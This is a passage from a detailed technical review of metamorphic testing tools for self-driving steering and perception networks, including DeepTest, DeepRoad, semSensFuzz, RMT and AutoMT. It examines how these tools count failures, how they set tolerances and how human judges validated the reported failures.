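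An earlier experiment had shown why the turned views were needed. Bojarski and colleagues recalled in 2020 that they had first tried their network on Husky, a small wheeled robot. The training images included displaced views but no turned ones, and the robot drifted off the path after a few tens of metres. After the team added images with every pixel shifted left or right by the same amount, paired with steering corrections, the robot could drive the path.

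DeepTest's translation also moves every pixel sideways by the same amount, though it adds an equal vertical shift. NVIDIA changed the correct steering angle when it shifted an image, while DeepTest kept the original angle. The Husky result comes from one robot on one path, but it supports the geometric argument with evidence from actual driving. Tian and colleagues knew the 2016 paper, since they cite it as the inspiration for two of the three networks in Rambo.

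Developers still change the correct steering when they change the view. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance systems, trains its driving network in simulators built from real recordings. One simulator estimates the depth of every pixel and redraws the scene from the simulated car's position. A second model, which is given the next part of the recorded drive, supplies a path back towards the recorded route. The redrawn views are typically usable only within 4 metres of the recorded position. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also uses synthetic views to score driving systems, and its method measures how well they recover from errors better than replaying a fixed recording does.

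### Small shifts and loose cameras

Tian and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because they state their relation for geometric changes "with small parameter values", and it holds well for the smallest changes in their range. A 10-pixel shift calls for less than a degree of correction even on a slow road, which is within any tolerance DeepTest is likely to have used for Chauffeur. The problem is that the same relation also covers shifts ten times as large.

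Another defence is that a mounted camera can slip. If the camera turns 5 degrees in its bracket while the car keeps pointing down the road, the picture shifts by 50 pixels and the correct steering angle doesn't change. In one respect, the shifted picture matches a slipped camera better than a turned car, because any part of the bonnet in view moves along with the road. If the car had turned, the bonnet would stay in the same place in the picture. Tian and colleagues say they meant to simulate different camera perspectives, so a slipped camera is a fair reading of their test.

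The same view of the road requires a steering correction if the car has turned but not if the camera has slipped, so a network that sees only the road can't steer correctly in both cases. Engineers can correct for camera position before the image reaches the network. NVIDIA's software does this by warping every image so that it appears to come from a standard position on the car. A failure on a shifted image may therefore reveal a real weakness in a car without such a step, but it isn't evidence that the network steered badly for the view it received.

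A tester can avoid the ambiguity by not changing the road's geometry. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) keeps the lane's direction and angle fixed and changes the background, adds snow or narrows the lane. Narrowing can still change the correct steering angle, because moving only one edge of a lane inwards by half a metre moves its centre by 25 centimetres.

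Other recent relations have the same problem in a simulator. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) presents CoCoMagic, a tool that looks for differences between two versions of a driving system. Six of its eleven relations, all taken from earlier work, require a car that is trying to avoid an obstacle to keep the same steering when the tester changes, for instance, the car's speed, size or position. The tester can change the position by starting the car in another lane, where there may be nothing to steer around. Speed also affects the correct steering angle. In the table above, tripling the speed cuts the correction to a third.

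CoCoMagic checks that the original scene contains an obstacle the car can detect. It also compares two versions, so an unsound relation counts against both. But the version that responds more sensibly to its new lane could still appear worse.

### Ranges based on human performance

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues propose using people as the standard for how large a change a test should be allowed to make. By that standard, a network should cope with any change that doesn't affect human perception. They divide the resulting requirements into invariant ones, where the output must stay the same when the input changes, and equivariant ones, where the output must change by a corresponding amount.

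Their example is a network that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. If an object moves 50 pixels to the right, its box must move with it (an equivariant requirement), while the object's name and the size of the box must stay the same (an invariant requirement). In the general form p(f(x)) = g(p(x)), an invariant requirement is one where g leaves the output unchanged. For a steering network, a change in brightness calls for an invariant requirement, and a sideways shift calls for an equivariant one, in which g adds the steering correction. NVIDIA's label adjustment is such a g. To use one in a test, the tester needs to know the car's speed and the camera's lens, which a stored image doesn't supply.

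The method has three steps: decide which changes leave human judgement the same or alter it predictably, define each change mathematically, and search for the strongest setting that people tolerate. In a first demonstration, Hu and colleagues used an image-quality formula instead of human judges. They added noise that was invisible according to the formula, and the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light.

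In a larger study, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. They tested eight alterations, including frost, blur and changes of brightness. Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture. The researchers scored the visible damage to each altered picture from 0 to 1 and looked for the score at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals.

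For frost, that limit was 0.84 on one collection of photographs and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution, so a limit applies only to the kind of images that people judged. It also depends on whether people had to maintain their accuracy or keep giving the same answers. For contrast on the first collection, the limit was 0.77 for maintaining accuracy and 0.28 for giving the same answers. With 95 percent confidence, none of the 13 image-recognition networks in the study met the human-based requirements.

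This is a far better basis for choosing the strength of fog or blur than a round number of settings. It doesn't help with shifts, because none of the eight alterations moves anything in the picture, and Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded changes that equivariant relations can cover. Their score measures how much harder a picture has become to see. A road shifted by 50 pixels is as easy to see as before, but a person will steer differently.

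Steering is also poorly suited to a yes-or-no task, such as judging whether a picture contains a car, because ten good drivers could choose ten slightly different angles for the same bend. Before a researcher can say that fog has made drivers worse, someone must decide how far apart two angles can be and still count as equally good, which is the tolerance problem again. Recording many drivers would show how much their angles vary, but not how much variation is safe.

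Even a single agreed steering angle wouldn't determine the path a car follows. Bojarski and colleagues point out that the path also depends on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. NVIDIA's newer networks therefore output a path for the car to follow, and a separate controller does the steering.

A driving version of the experiment could put people in a simulator, alter the view and record where the car goes. With fog, it could show how thick the fog must be before drivers start to stray. With a shifted view, it would measure how drivers correct for the shift, which would help define g rather than set a limit within which the old angle still applies. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier work had, especially for blur, but it also compared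 them only on recognising objects.

### Wrong answers that pass

An outdated expected answer also produces false passes. Suppose a network steers straight on a straight road and still does so after the tester shifts the picture by 50 pixels. DeepTest records a pass because the two answers match. But if the car had really turned by 5.2 degrees, the turn equivalent to that shift, steering straight at 30 kilometres an hour would take it a metre off its line in 1.3 seconds. For a 100-pixel shift, it would take 0.7 seconds. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator stopped the network and counted a human intervention when the car was one metre from the lane centre.

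A network that hardly responds to shifts in the image can therefore get a lower failure count than one that has learned to recover from them. DeepTest's ε filter doesn't remove the problem, because it can let such shifts through. Inspecting the reported failures won't reveal it either, because false passes don't appear among them. When a shift changes the correct steering angle, satisfying the relation can guarantee the wrong behaviour. *MarMot* (2023), which applies metamorphic relations to cars while they drive, notes more generally that satisfying a relation doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

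Correcting the expected answer removes this kind of false pass but can still allow another, which NVIDIA discovered in mid-2019. Its engineers tested networks in a simulator that warped real recordings to show the view from wherever the simulated car had gone. The networks' scores kept rising while their driving on real roads became less stable. A clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly when tested on recordings of lane changes, which had been included by accident.

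The networks were responding to distortions left by the warping. Lampposts and other upright objects lean when software treats them as part of a flat road, and the lean depends on how far the simulated car has strayed from the recorded path. A network could follow the human driver's path by steering to reduce the distortion, without relying on the road. A network trained on shifted images could use DeepTest's black bands in the same way, because the band is as wide as the shift.

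To measure the effect, Bojarski and colleagues drove the same highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and ran the simulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should settle in the same lane position both times. They scored networks from 0 percent, for no influence from the recorded path, to 100 percent, for copying the human driver's position. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50 percent. Networks trained on lane centres marked by people scored below 5 percent and drove very well on real roads. Goff and colleagues report in 2025 that their driving network also takes this shortcut, using the distortions in redrawn views to predict what to do next.

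## How DeepRoad counted failures in generated snow and rain

DeepTest's shifts and slants can change the correct steering angle. Changing the weather avoids this problem because the road stays in the same place, but the tester has to imitate the weather. Zhang and colleagues thought earlier tools did this badly, so they built DeepRoad, which generates snow and rain with a neural network. At its tightest tolerance, DeepRoad counted 23,453 failures in three steering networks. Most came from one network, Autumn, whose results in rain are hard to believe.

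### Flaws in the network and flaws in the test

To make their case, Zhang and colleagues reprinted five pictures from earlier tools. Three came from DeepTest, one with black borders, one with fog and one with rain. The other two, one with a coloured patch and one with black holes, came from DeepXplore, a 2017 tool that searches for images on which several networks disagree. DeepTest's rainy pictures also lack the blur that a wet windscreen or camera usually causes in real rain. Simple filters can't produce snow, because the road and the trees beside it need new textures.

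DeepRoad tries to avoid false failure reports by generating pictures realistic enough that any failure can be attributed to the network. This works only if the pictures are realistic and the steering angle for each original picture is still correct for the generated one.

### Making snow from unpaired footage

The ideal training material would be pairs of photographs taken from the same spot, one in sunshine and one in snow. Such pairs are very rare, so DeepRoad uses UNIT, an image-translation network from 2017 that learns from two unrelated piles of pictures. For each kind of weather UNIT has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a list of numbers, and a generator, which turns such a list back into a picture. Sunny and snowy pictures of the same scene should end up with the same list. To add snow to a sunny frame x, DeepRoad therefore encodes it as a sunny picture and decodes it as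 a snowy one:

snowy version of x = G_snow(E_sun(x)),

where E stands for an encoder and G for a generator.

Training pushes UNIT towards three goals. Encoding and decoding a picture within the same weather should give back the original. A generated picture should fool a discriminator, a further network that learns at the same time to tell generated pictures from real ones. (A generator and discriminator trained against each other make up a generative adversarial network, or GAN.) And a sunny frame translated into snow and back again should return almost unchanged:

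x ≈ G_sun(E_snow(G_snow(E_sun(x)))).

The round trip discourages UNIT from losing a car, because the car has to reappear on the way back. But the second half of the system may be able to recover a car that a person couldn't make out in the snowy picture. None of the three goals involves the steering angle or compares one frame with the next.

The snow and the rain each came from 1,000 frames of YouTube video. Zhang and colleagues named one video for each in a first version of the paper, from February 2018. The snow video shows a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, at seven in the morning. The rain video, presumably made for its sound, is called "Rain on a car roof - 1 hour - ASMR". They manually removed frames that showed moving wipers, because wipers could spoil the generated images, although a camera behind a windscreen would normally record them in hard rain.

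With only one video for each kind of weather, UNIT can't separate the weather from the video's other features, such as the camera, the light and the roadside. Zhang and colleagues remark with approval that one generated snow scene has a rather dark sky and light on the road in front of the car. UNIT had presumably changed the time of day from the sunny original to early morning, as well as adding snow. A failure on that frame could be due to the darkness rather than the snow.

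### The counts

DeepRoad runs a steering network on each seed image and on its snowy or rainy copy, and counts a failure when

|prediction for the seed − prediction for the copy| > ε,

where ε is the tolerance in degrees. (DeepTest used the same letter for its filter.) Every network gets the same tolerance, whereas DeepTest allowed less accurate networks larger errors. Zhang and colleagues don't say which tolerance they consider right, but they report four.

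| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The Autumn network accounts for 72 percent of all failures at the tightest tolerance, 10 degrees, and 95 percent at the loosest, 40 degrees. Without it, the total drops from 23,453 to 6,539 at 10 degrees and from 16,256 to 738 at 40. Most of DeepTest's total also came from one network, Rambo, in fog. In both studies, the network with the most failures compares neighbouring frames directly.

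Like DeepTest, DeepRoad doesn't report a failure rate. The paper lists two sunny test clips, of 15,212 and 5,614 frames, but doesn't specify which clip produced which count. Autumn's 11,635 failures in snow can't all have come from the shorter clip. If the snow test used only the longer clip, Autumn failed on 76 percent of the frames and Chauffeur on 32 percent. If it used both, the figures are 56 and 23 percent. The rain test could have used either clip or both, so Autumn's 5,279 failures in rain could be 94 percent of the shorter clip, 35 percent of the longer one or 25 percent of the two together. The counts for snow and rain can't be compared until the clips used are known, since the snow test may have had more frames.

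Zhang and colleagues also use the counts to rank the networks by robustness. They put Rwightman first, although they say the other two ranked higher in the Udacity contest. (Ul Haq and colleagues found no score for Autumn on the final leaderboard.) The ranking is unreliable even if every picture is valid, because a network that barely responds to the road also gets a low count. Comparing Rwightman's steering angles with the human driver's would help to show whether it is robust or just unresponsive.

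### 5,279 at every tolerance

Autumn's count for rain is the same at every threshold from 10 to 40 degrees, so every frame with a gap above 10 degrees also had a gap above 40. The other networks' counts in rain drop by at least 90 percent over the same range. Autumn also has very large gaps in snow, but 1,396 of its snow frames have gaps between 10 and 40 degrees. Rain that made the road harder to see should cause small errors on some frames and large ones on others.

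The size of the gaps is strange too. Tian and colleagues give the Udacity data a maximum steering angle of 25 degrees to either side, so two predictions within that range can differ by at most 50 degrees. For a gap above 40, Autumn would have to steer more than 15 degrees one way in the sun and hard the other way in the rain. It can seldom have done the first. On the shorter clip the human driver's angles have a root mean square of 5.2 degrees on this scale, and Autumn's error, as Ul Haq and colleagues measured it, was 1.2. The root mean square of Autumn's own predictions is then at most 6.4 degrees, and the share of frames on which it steered 15 degrees or more can't exceed

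(6.4 / 15)² ≈ 18 percent,

or about 1,000 frames. If the rain test used this clip, at least 4,200 of the 5,279 rainy predictions must have been outside the range altogether.

However, the 25-degree scale may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't state how they converted the networks' outputs into degrees. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) reads the same labels as steering-wheel angles in radians, so a label of 1 means 57 degrees. A gap of 40 degrees is then 0.7 on the label scale and fits easily between −1 and +1.

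The roads in the clips suggest that the labels are steering-wheel angles in radians. A label of 0.2 is typical of the shorter clip. On the 25-degree scale, it means that the front wheels turn by 5 degrees, which takes a car with 2.8 metres between its axles round a bend with a radius of 32 metres. That is a hairpin, but Zhang and colleagues describe both clips as highway driving. If the label is a steering-wheel angle in radians, and the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels (a common ratio), the radius is about 210 metres, an ordinary bend. A label of 1 would then mean a front-wheel angle of about 4 degrees instead of 25, and DeepTest's tolerance for Chauffeur would shrink from 3.4 or 13.7 degrees to about 0.5 or 2 degrees at the wheels.

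A change of scale makes gaps of 40 degrees possible, but it doesn't explain why no frame had a gap between 10 and 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it uses no history, unlike a network with a built-in memory of earlier frames. This explanation is weak. Autumn has no such memory, but it does use some history, because optical flow compares frames. And a lack of memory should make predictions more erratic, which would spread the gaps out.

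Flicker is a more likely cause of at least some of the failures, though this is an inference. DeepRoad translates each frame separately, so the texture of a patch of wet road may change between one frame and the next, a twentieth of a second later. Optical flow would register the change as movement. UNIT also could not have learned how rain moves, because Zhang and colleagues thinned out the YouTube footage to avoid similar neighbouring frames. They took a thousand frames from a 69-minute video, or about one every four seconds.

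A result from Ul Haq and colleagues supports this. They matched stretches of the real test video with sunny simulator videos that had similar steering, and compared each network's average error on the two. The errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees (on the 25-degree scale) in 96 percent of the pairs for Autumn and 66 percent for Chauffeur. They suggest that Chauffeur had come to rely too heavily on the texture of real images, and that Autumn's optical-flow step prevented the same problem. Autumn therefore performed better than Chauffeur on artificial scenery when the video ran smoothly, but far worse when DeepRoad generated the frames one by one. Colour is unlikely to be the cause, since turning the Udacity images grey changed the networks' predictions by no more than 0.006 degrees on average.

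Flicker alone would still produce gaps of all sizes. The constant row looks more like an output stuck at one extreme value, which could come from a mistake in preparing the rainy frames, such as putting the pixel values on the wrong scale or the frames in the wrong order. The network could also have a genuine fault, because real rain also moves across the picture and leaves reflections on the road, and a network that steers by apparent motion might steer incorrectly in it.

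DeepRoad could have used UNIT, its image generator, to narrow down the cause of the failures. UNIT can encode a sunny frame and decode it as sunny again, which puts the frame through a similar process without changing the weather. If Autumn failed on those copies too, rain would not be the cause. Testing Autumn on real footage of a drive in the rain would be more direct.

### What nobody checked

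Tian and colleagues looked through DeepTest's reported failures and marked 130 as false. Zhang and colleagues report no such inspection, so there is no estimate of what share of DeepRoad's reported failures are real. They print a few generated scenes next to YouTube frames and let readers judge the quality, an approach they call "quite straightforward but less objective". They considered the Inception Score, which rates generated images automatically with an image-recognition network, but cite a critique that found it a poor guide for comparing image generators.

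A few good sample images don't show that thousands of reported failures are valid, even if the developers picked the samples fairly. The failures are the frames where a network's prediction changed most, and a bad translation of a frame into snow or rain can change the prediction. Bad images may therefore be common among the reported failures even if they are rare among all the generated images. Someone would have to inspect a random sample of the failures to find out.

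Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control what UNIT generates and that trees or cars may vanish, which could undermine the metamorphic relation. Losing a tree seldom changes the correct steering angle. Networks may use other cars as a guide, though, so a missing car can matter even when the correct angle stays the same. Du and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture influenced one of their steering networks and found other vehicles and their shadows as well as road markings. The most serious change would be a road edge or lane line moving or disappearing, since the steering angle depends on it.

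Even realistic snow can also hide lane lines. In arguing for input checks, Zhang and colleagues note that a network trained in sunshine may go wrong on a snow-covered road because the markings it relies on have disappeared. Human drivers slow down on such roads and often follow the tracks of earlier cars, which needn't run along the middle of the lane. The relation assumes that they would steer as they did on the dry road. A 40-degree difference in steering angle is probably bad driving in any weather, but some of Chauffeur's 4,839 failures in snow at the 10-degree threshold could be reasonable responses to hidden lanes.

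Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, count a failure only when the car hits something or leaves the road. This requires a simulator but avoids the need to choose a correct steering angle or a tolerance.

Testers still translate images with GANs. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) presents ORBIT, a GAN-based testing tool, and describes TACTIC, which generates rain, fog, snow and night and checks whether driving networks stay consistent. The paper also describes a more cautious use of diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. Testers use them to replace only parts of a picture that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the background, so that they don't have to work out a new answer. They can't add snow to the road this way, because it would cover the part of the picture that matters most.

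### A validator that rejects real weather

DeepRoad's second half, the validator, is meant to warn a moving car when an image is unlike the training data. Ideally, it would check whether the image comes from the same distribution as the training images, but nobody can specify that distribution, so it measures the image's distance from the training images instead.

DeepRoad's validator compares 600 new images with 600 training images. VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, first turns each image into a long list of features describing its content and texture. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces each list to three numbers that preserve as much of the variation among the 1,200 images as possible. The validator averages the distances from each new image to its 100 nearest training images and rejects the new image if the average exceeds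 a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested the validator on real sunny, rainy and snowy footage. Most of the sunny images had distances between 0 and 3, and nearly all the rainy and snowy ones were above 2, so no threshold separates them cleanly. With a threshold of 2.5, the validator rejected all the rainy images, 85 percent of the snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones.

The experiment makes the separation look easier than it would be on the road. Half the images that determine the three numbers are new, so if those are all snowy, the difference between sun and snow will dominate. A car has to judge each image as it arrives rather than in a batch. The rain and snow images also came from YouTube, while the sunny ones came from the same Udacity project as the training set. Without sunny footage from a different camera, nobody can tell how much of the validator's response was due to the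 weather rather than the camera.

The validator rejected about 1,236 of 1,800 images (600 each of sunny, rainy and snowy scenes), all of which were real camera footage. A tester who used it to filter images before counting failures would lose all the rainy images, most of the snowy ones and a fifth of the ordinary sunny ones.

The two halves of DeepRoad also conflict. The first counts a failure when a network trained in sunshine changes its steering in snow, while the second classifies snow as an input that the same network shouldn't have to handle. Zhang and colleagues wanted authentic images for the validator experiment, so they didn't run the validator on their generated ones. If it had rejected the generated images, nearly all of DeepRoad's failures would be on inputs that are invalid by its own standard. If it had accepted them, the generated snow and rain would differ from real snow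 and rain in the very features the validator measures.

Being unlike the training data is also an unreliable sign that a network will fail on an image. Stocco and Calzana rebuilt DeepRoad's validator from its description, since the code wasn't public, and gave it 3,000 training images instead of 600. They used it to predict crashes and departures from the road in a simulator with rain, snow, fog and darkness. Their own tool, SelfOracle, scored about twice as high on a measure that combines precision with the share of these incidents predicted. SelfOracle also looks for unfamiliar images, using a network trained to reproduce ordinary driving scenes and flagging those it reproduces badly, so DeepRoad's lower score is partly due to how it measures distance from the training data. But even SelfOracle, in one configuration, raised 453 alarms while NVIDIA's steering network drove in unfamiliar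 conditions, and in 304 of those cases the car neither crashed nor left the road in the next few seconds.

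## What people found when they inspected failures of driving systems

Tian and colleagues judged 2 percent of DeepTest's failures false, and DeepRoad's developers published no such check. Later groups have asked people to judge altered driving pictures, or a network's outputs for them, and the share of bad tests they found ranges from 0 to 75 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in who judged, what they had to decide, which cases they saw and how many votes it took to reject a test.

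### Cars and people pasted into street photographs

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) give the most detailed breakdown in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*. They tested five segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. Their seed images came from Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs with pixels labelled by people.

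The semSensFuzz method repaints a car in a photograph, or copies in a car or a person from another photograph. When it pastes in a car, it also relabels those pixels as "car" in the correct answer. This equivariant relation avoids the outdated answers that DeepTest's shifts produced.

Woodlief and colleagues made 50,000 pictures of each kind and ran all five networks on them. They scored a network by the percentage of pixels it labelled correctly, and counted a failure when the score was at least one percentage point lower than on the seed image. The 750,000 runs produced 1,210 failures (0.16 percent), which they call inconsistencies. Pasted cars caused 877 of them, pasted people 280 and repainted cars 53. In one case a pasted person hid part of a bus, and the network EfficientPS relabelled the bus as a train. The 1,210 failures came from only 884 pictures, because several networks can fail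 on the same picture, so one badly made picture can produce several false failures.

The three authors then inspected every picture that caused a drop of 5 points or more, and a tenth of those that caused smaller drops. Each author classified a picture as a true positive if it could show a possible arrangement of the real world, and as a false positive if it could not. A picture counted as a false positive if any of the three classified it as one. The table gives the share of false positives for each network and size of drop.

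| Network | Drop of 1 to 5 points | Drop of 5 to 10 points | Drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | no cases |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | no cases |

Many of these percentages are based on only a few pictures. Woodlief and colleagues don't give the counts, but they report that only 20 drops in the study exceeded 10 points, so the last column covers 20 pictures in total. EfficientPS's 53 percent must therefore be 8 of 15 or 9 of 17. NVIDIA's 50 percent is then 1 of 2 or 2 of 4, and SDCNet's 0 percent is based on either one picture or three. Across the three networks, 9 or 10 of the 20 largest drops were false. In the middle column, 67 percent could be as little as 2 of 3.

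The first column is based on more cases, but still not many. NVIDIA's network had 211 failures, so a sample of a tenth of the moderate ones is about 20 pictures, and the 11 percent that were false is probably two. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 35 percent. EfficientPS had 477 failures, so its 43 percent is the most reliable figure in the table. If each network's rate for moderate drops held for all its failures, about a third of the 1,210 total would be false.

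For most of the networks, failures with larger drops were more often false, perhaps because the worst-made pictures confuse networks the most. Developers who used the size of the drop to decide which failures to look at first, as the paper suggests they could, would therefore start with the group that contains the most false ones.

### What made the pictures impossible

semSensFuzz pastes a car at the same position in the frame that it had in its own photograph, so that its size will suit its distance. This works only if both photographs have the same vanishing point, the spot where the edges of a straight road appear to meet. Exact matches are rare, so the software divides the picture into quadrants and accepts any photograph whose vanishing point falls in the same one. Some pasted cars therefore look much too small for their surroundings.

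The software places other cars on top of things already in the picture. In one picture, a car covers a person walking a dog. The software allows pixels to overlap because a nearby car can realistically hide a distant pedestrian, but it has no measure of distance to distinguish that from a collision.

Lighting also causes problems. The software compares the brightness of the pasted object with that of the area it will cover, but it can still place a car with a bright reflection under a cloudy sky. Pasted objects have no shadows, because drawing them would require knowing the positions of the sun and everything else in the scene. Repainting is safer, though it can turn brake lights blue or leave blotches on a car with strong glare.

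Under the strict standard, a picture with a missing shadow and a picture of a car on top of a pedestrian are both impossible. But the missing shadow is a much smaller flaw, and most drivers would still expect the network to detect a truck without one. The false rates would be more useful if they separated flaws that could explain the network's mistake from flaws that probably had nothing to do with it.

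Woodlief and colleagues respond to the high rates of false failures by arguing that a person can reject a bad picture in a few seconds, and that only a few hundred of 150,000 tests are worth looking at. That is a fair answer for a developer looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the total number of reported failures.

### How the voting rule changes the rate

Woodlief and colleagues call their one-vote rule conservative. It guards against overstating how many genuine failures the tool found, but it raises the false rate by more than one might expect.

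Suppose that 10 percent of a set of pictures are invalid, and that each judge is wrong about one picture in five, independently of the other judges. The results then vary greatly with the rule used to combine their judgments.

| Rule | Share of pictures called invalid |
|---|---|
| One judge decides | 26% |
| One vote out of three is enough to reject | 54% |
| A majority of five decides | 15% |
| Four of five must agree, and other pictures are dropped | 11% |

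The last rule comes closest to the true 10 percent, but it discards about a quarter of the pictures. It also works less well in practice than in this example, because real judges don't make mistakes independently. A faint mismatch in the lighting is hard for everyone to judge, so the rule will drop many of the flawed pictures, and the rest will look better than the full set.

The effect of a different rule on a published rate depends on how often the three authors who judged the pictures agreed, which Woodlief and colleagues don't report. If the three had always agreed, EfficientPS's 43 percent would be the same under majority voting. If each had rejected pictures independently and at the same rate, majority voting would have given about 8 percent.

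### What drivers thought of RMT's failures

To catch wrong expected answers and harmless deviations, people have to judge the network's output as well as its input. In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Deng, Zheng and colleagues asked drivers to judge both the inputs and the outputs.

Deng and colleagues' tool, RMT, lets a tester write a metamorphic relation as a rule in plain English, such as "If a pedestrian appears on the roadside, then the ego-vehicle should slow down". (The ego-vehicle is the car under test.) RMT determines which change to make, applies it with one of several image generators, and compares the network's predictions before and after. Deng and colleagues tried seven rules on 942 test images from A2D2, a German driving dataset. They tested Epoch, one of the Udacity networks, and two networks adapted from image recognition, VGG16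 and ResNet101. The networks predicted steering angle for Rules 5 and 6 and speed for the other five.

| Rule | Tests | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrian at the roadside: slow down | 532 | 294 | 46 | 68 |
| 2. Speed limit sign at the roadside: slow down | 425 | 244 | 39 | 63 |
| 3. Pedestrian at the roadside: slow down by at least 30% | 532 | 521 | 509 | 510 |
| 4. Pedestrian at the roadside, then closer: slow down, then slow down more | 335 | 239 | 115 | 74 |
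| 5. Lane lines removed: same steering | 476 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| 6. Buildings replaced with trees: same steering | 604 | 9 | 256 | 0 |
| 7. Day turned into night: slow down | 942 | 877 | 273 | 226 |
| All | 3,846 | 2,184 | 1,314 | 941 |

Rules 1 and 3 use the same pictures. VGG16 failed on 46 of them when any reduction in speed was enough to pass, and on 509 when the reduction had to be at least 30 percent. When it had to be at least 10 percent, all three networks failed on roughly nine in ten pictures or more. VGG16 and ResNet101 therefore usually predicted only a slightly lower speed, while Epoch predicted no reduction on more than half of the pictures. More than half of ResNet101's failures came from Rule 3.

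For the human study, Deng and colleagues drew 345 pairs of pictures at random, leaving out Rule 4, and showed them with VGG16's predictions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Eight workers rated each pair, scoring from 1 to 7 how real the altered picture looked and how reasonable the new prediction was. They did not know which predictions RMT had reported as failures. The researchers excluded three of the 64 workers for having less than a year's driving experience.

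| Rule | How real the picture looked | Reasonableness of predictions that passed | Reasonableness of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | mean about 6 | median 6 | median 6 |
| 2 | mean about 6 | median 6 | median 6 |
| 5 | mean above 5 | median 5 | median 6 |
| 6 | mean 4.7 | median 5 | mean 4 |
| 7 | mean above 5 | median 6 | mean 5 |

For most rules, drivers typically gave 6 out of 7 to predictions that RMT had reported as wrong (last column), although genuine failures should have received low ratings. Under Rule 5, they rated the failures higher than the passes. The average fell to the middle of the scale only under Rule 6, whose pictures also looked the least real. Rule 6 produced 256 of VGG16's 332 steering failures.

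Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people consistently regarded the failures as potential errors. They point out that the drivers saw very few failures under most rules, but that is a reason to draw no conclusion at all. Under Rules 1 and 3, failures made up 5.36 percent of the sample, for example 3 cases out of 56 or 6 out of 112. Under Rules 6 and 7, they made up about a third, and the ratings for those rules lean somewhat towards RMT.

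The sample contains better evidence about Rule 3. The 5.36 percent can only refer to Rule 1, because about 96 percent of the shared pictures would have been failures under Rule 3. Of the 486 pictures on which VGG16 passed Rule 1, it failed Rule 3 on 463. Most of the "passing" predictions for these pictures were therefore failures under the stricter rule, yet drivers gave them a median rating of 6 out of 7. The drivers evidently saw no need to slow down by 30 percent for someone standing beside the road. The pictures looked real and the expected change was in a sensible direction, but RMT required such a large change that most of VGG16's 509 failures were probably false.

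The workers didn't agree closely. Deng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It averaged 0.48 for realism and 0.37 for reasonableness. Deng and colleagues accept any value above 0, although researchers commonly want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Low pay may have contributed to the disagreement, since workers received half a dollar for a task of about 15 minutes.

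### More failures than DeepTest and DeepRoad

Deng and colleagues also compared RMT with the older tools DeepTest and DeepRoad, which they had to rebuild because they could find neither the code nor the trained models. They added rain to all 942 images in three ways and required the steering to stay within 1.39 degrees. VGG16 failed on 501 images with DeepTest-style rain, 541 with DeepRoad-style rain and 546 with rain from a newer generator in RMT. Epoch failed on 2, 11 and 20 images respectively, and ResNet101 on 0, 1 and 2.

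They then added a pedestrian to 532 of the rainy scenes. VGG16's failures rose from 99 to 301 with DeepTest's rain and from 80 to 321 with DeepRoad's.

The paper counts these increases as better fault detection. But nobody rated the pictures or the predictions, so the extra failures could just as well be false. In the first comparison, failure rates depended more on the network than on the tool. VGG16 failed on more than half the pictures whichever tool added the rain, and the other two networks hardly failed at all.

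### Fifteen drivers and a more recent generator

*AutoMT* repeated this kind of study in 2025 with short videos instead of single pictures, and with a better balance of passes and failures. Its developers drew 118 cases at random from those that had passed the tool's three automatic checks. Of the generated cases, 41 percent for German roads and 48 percent for Californian roads had passed. Fifteen licensed drivers compared each altered video with the original and rated its realism on a five-point scale. They rated 64.5 percent of the cases above neutral.

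The same drivers also judged whether the predicted speed or steering was reasonable after the change. The results divide the cases into four groups.

| | Drivers objected | Drivers found the motion reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoMT* reported a failure | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| *AutoMT* reported no failure | 19.0% | 36.9% |

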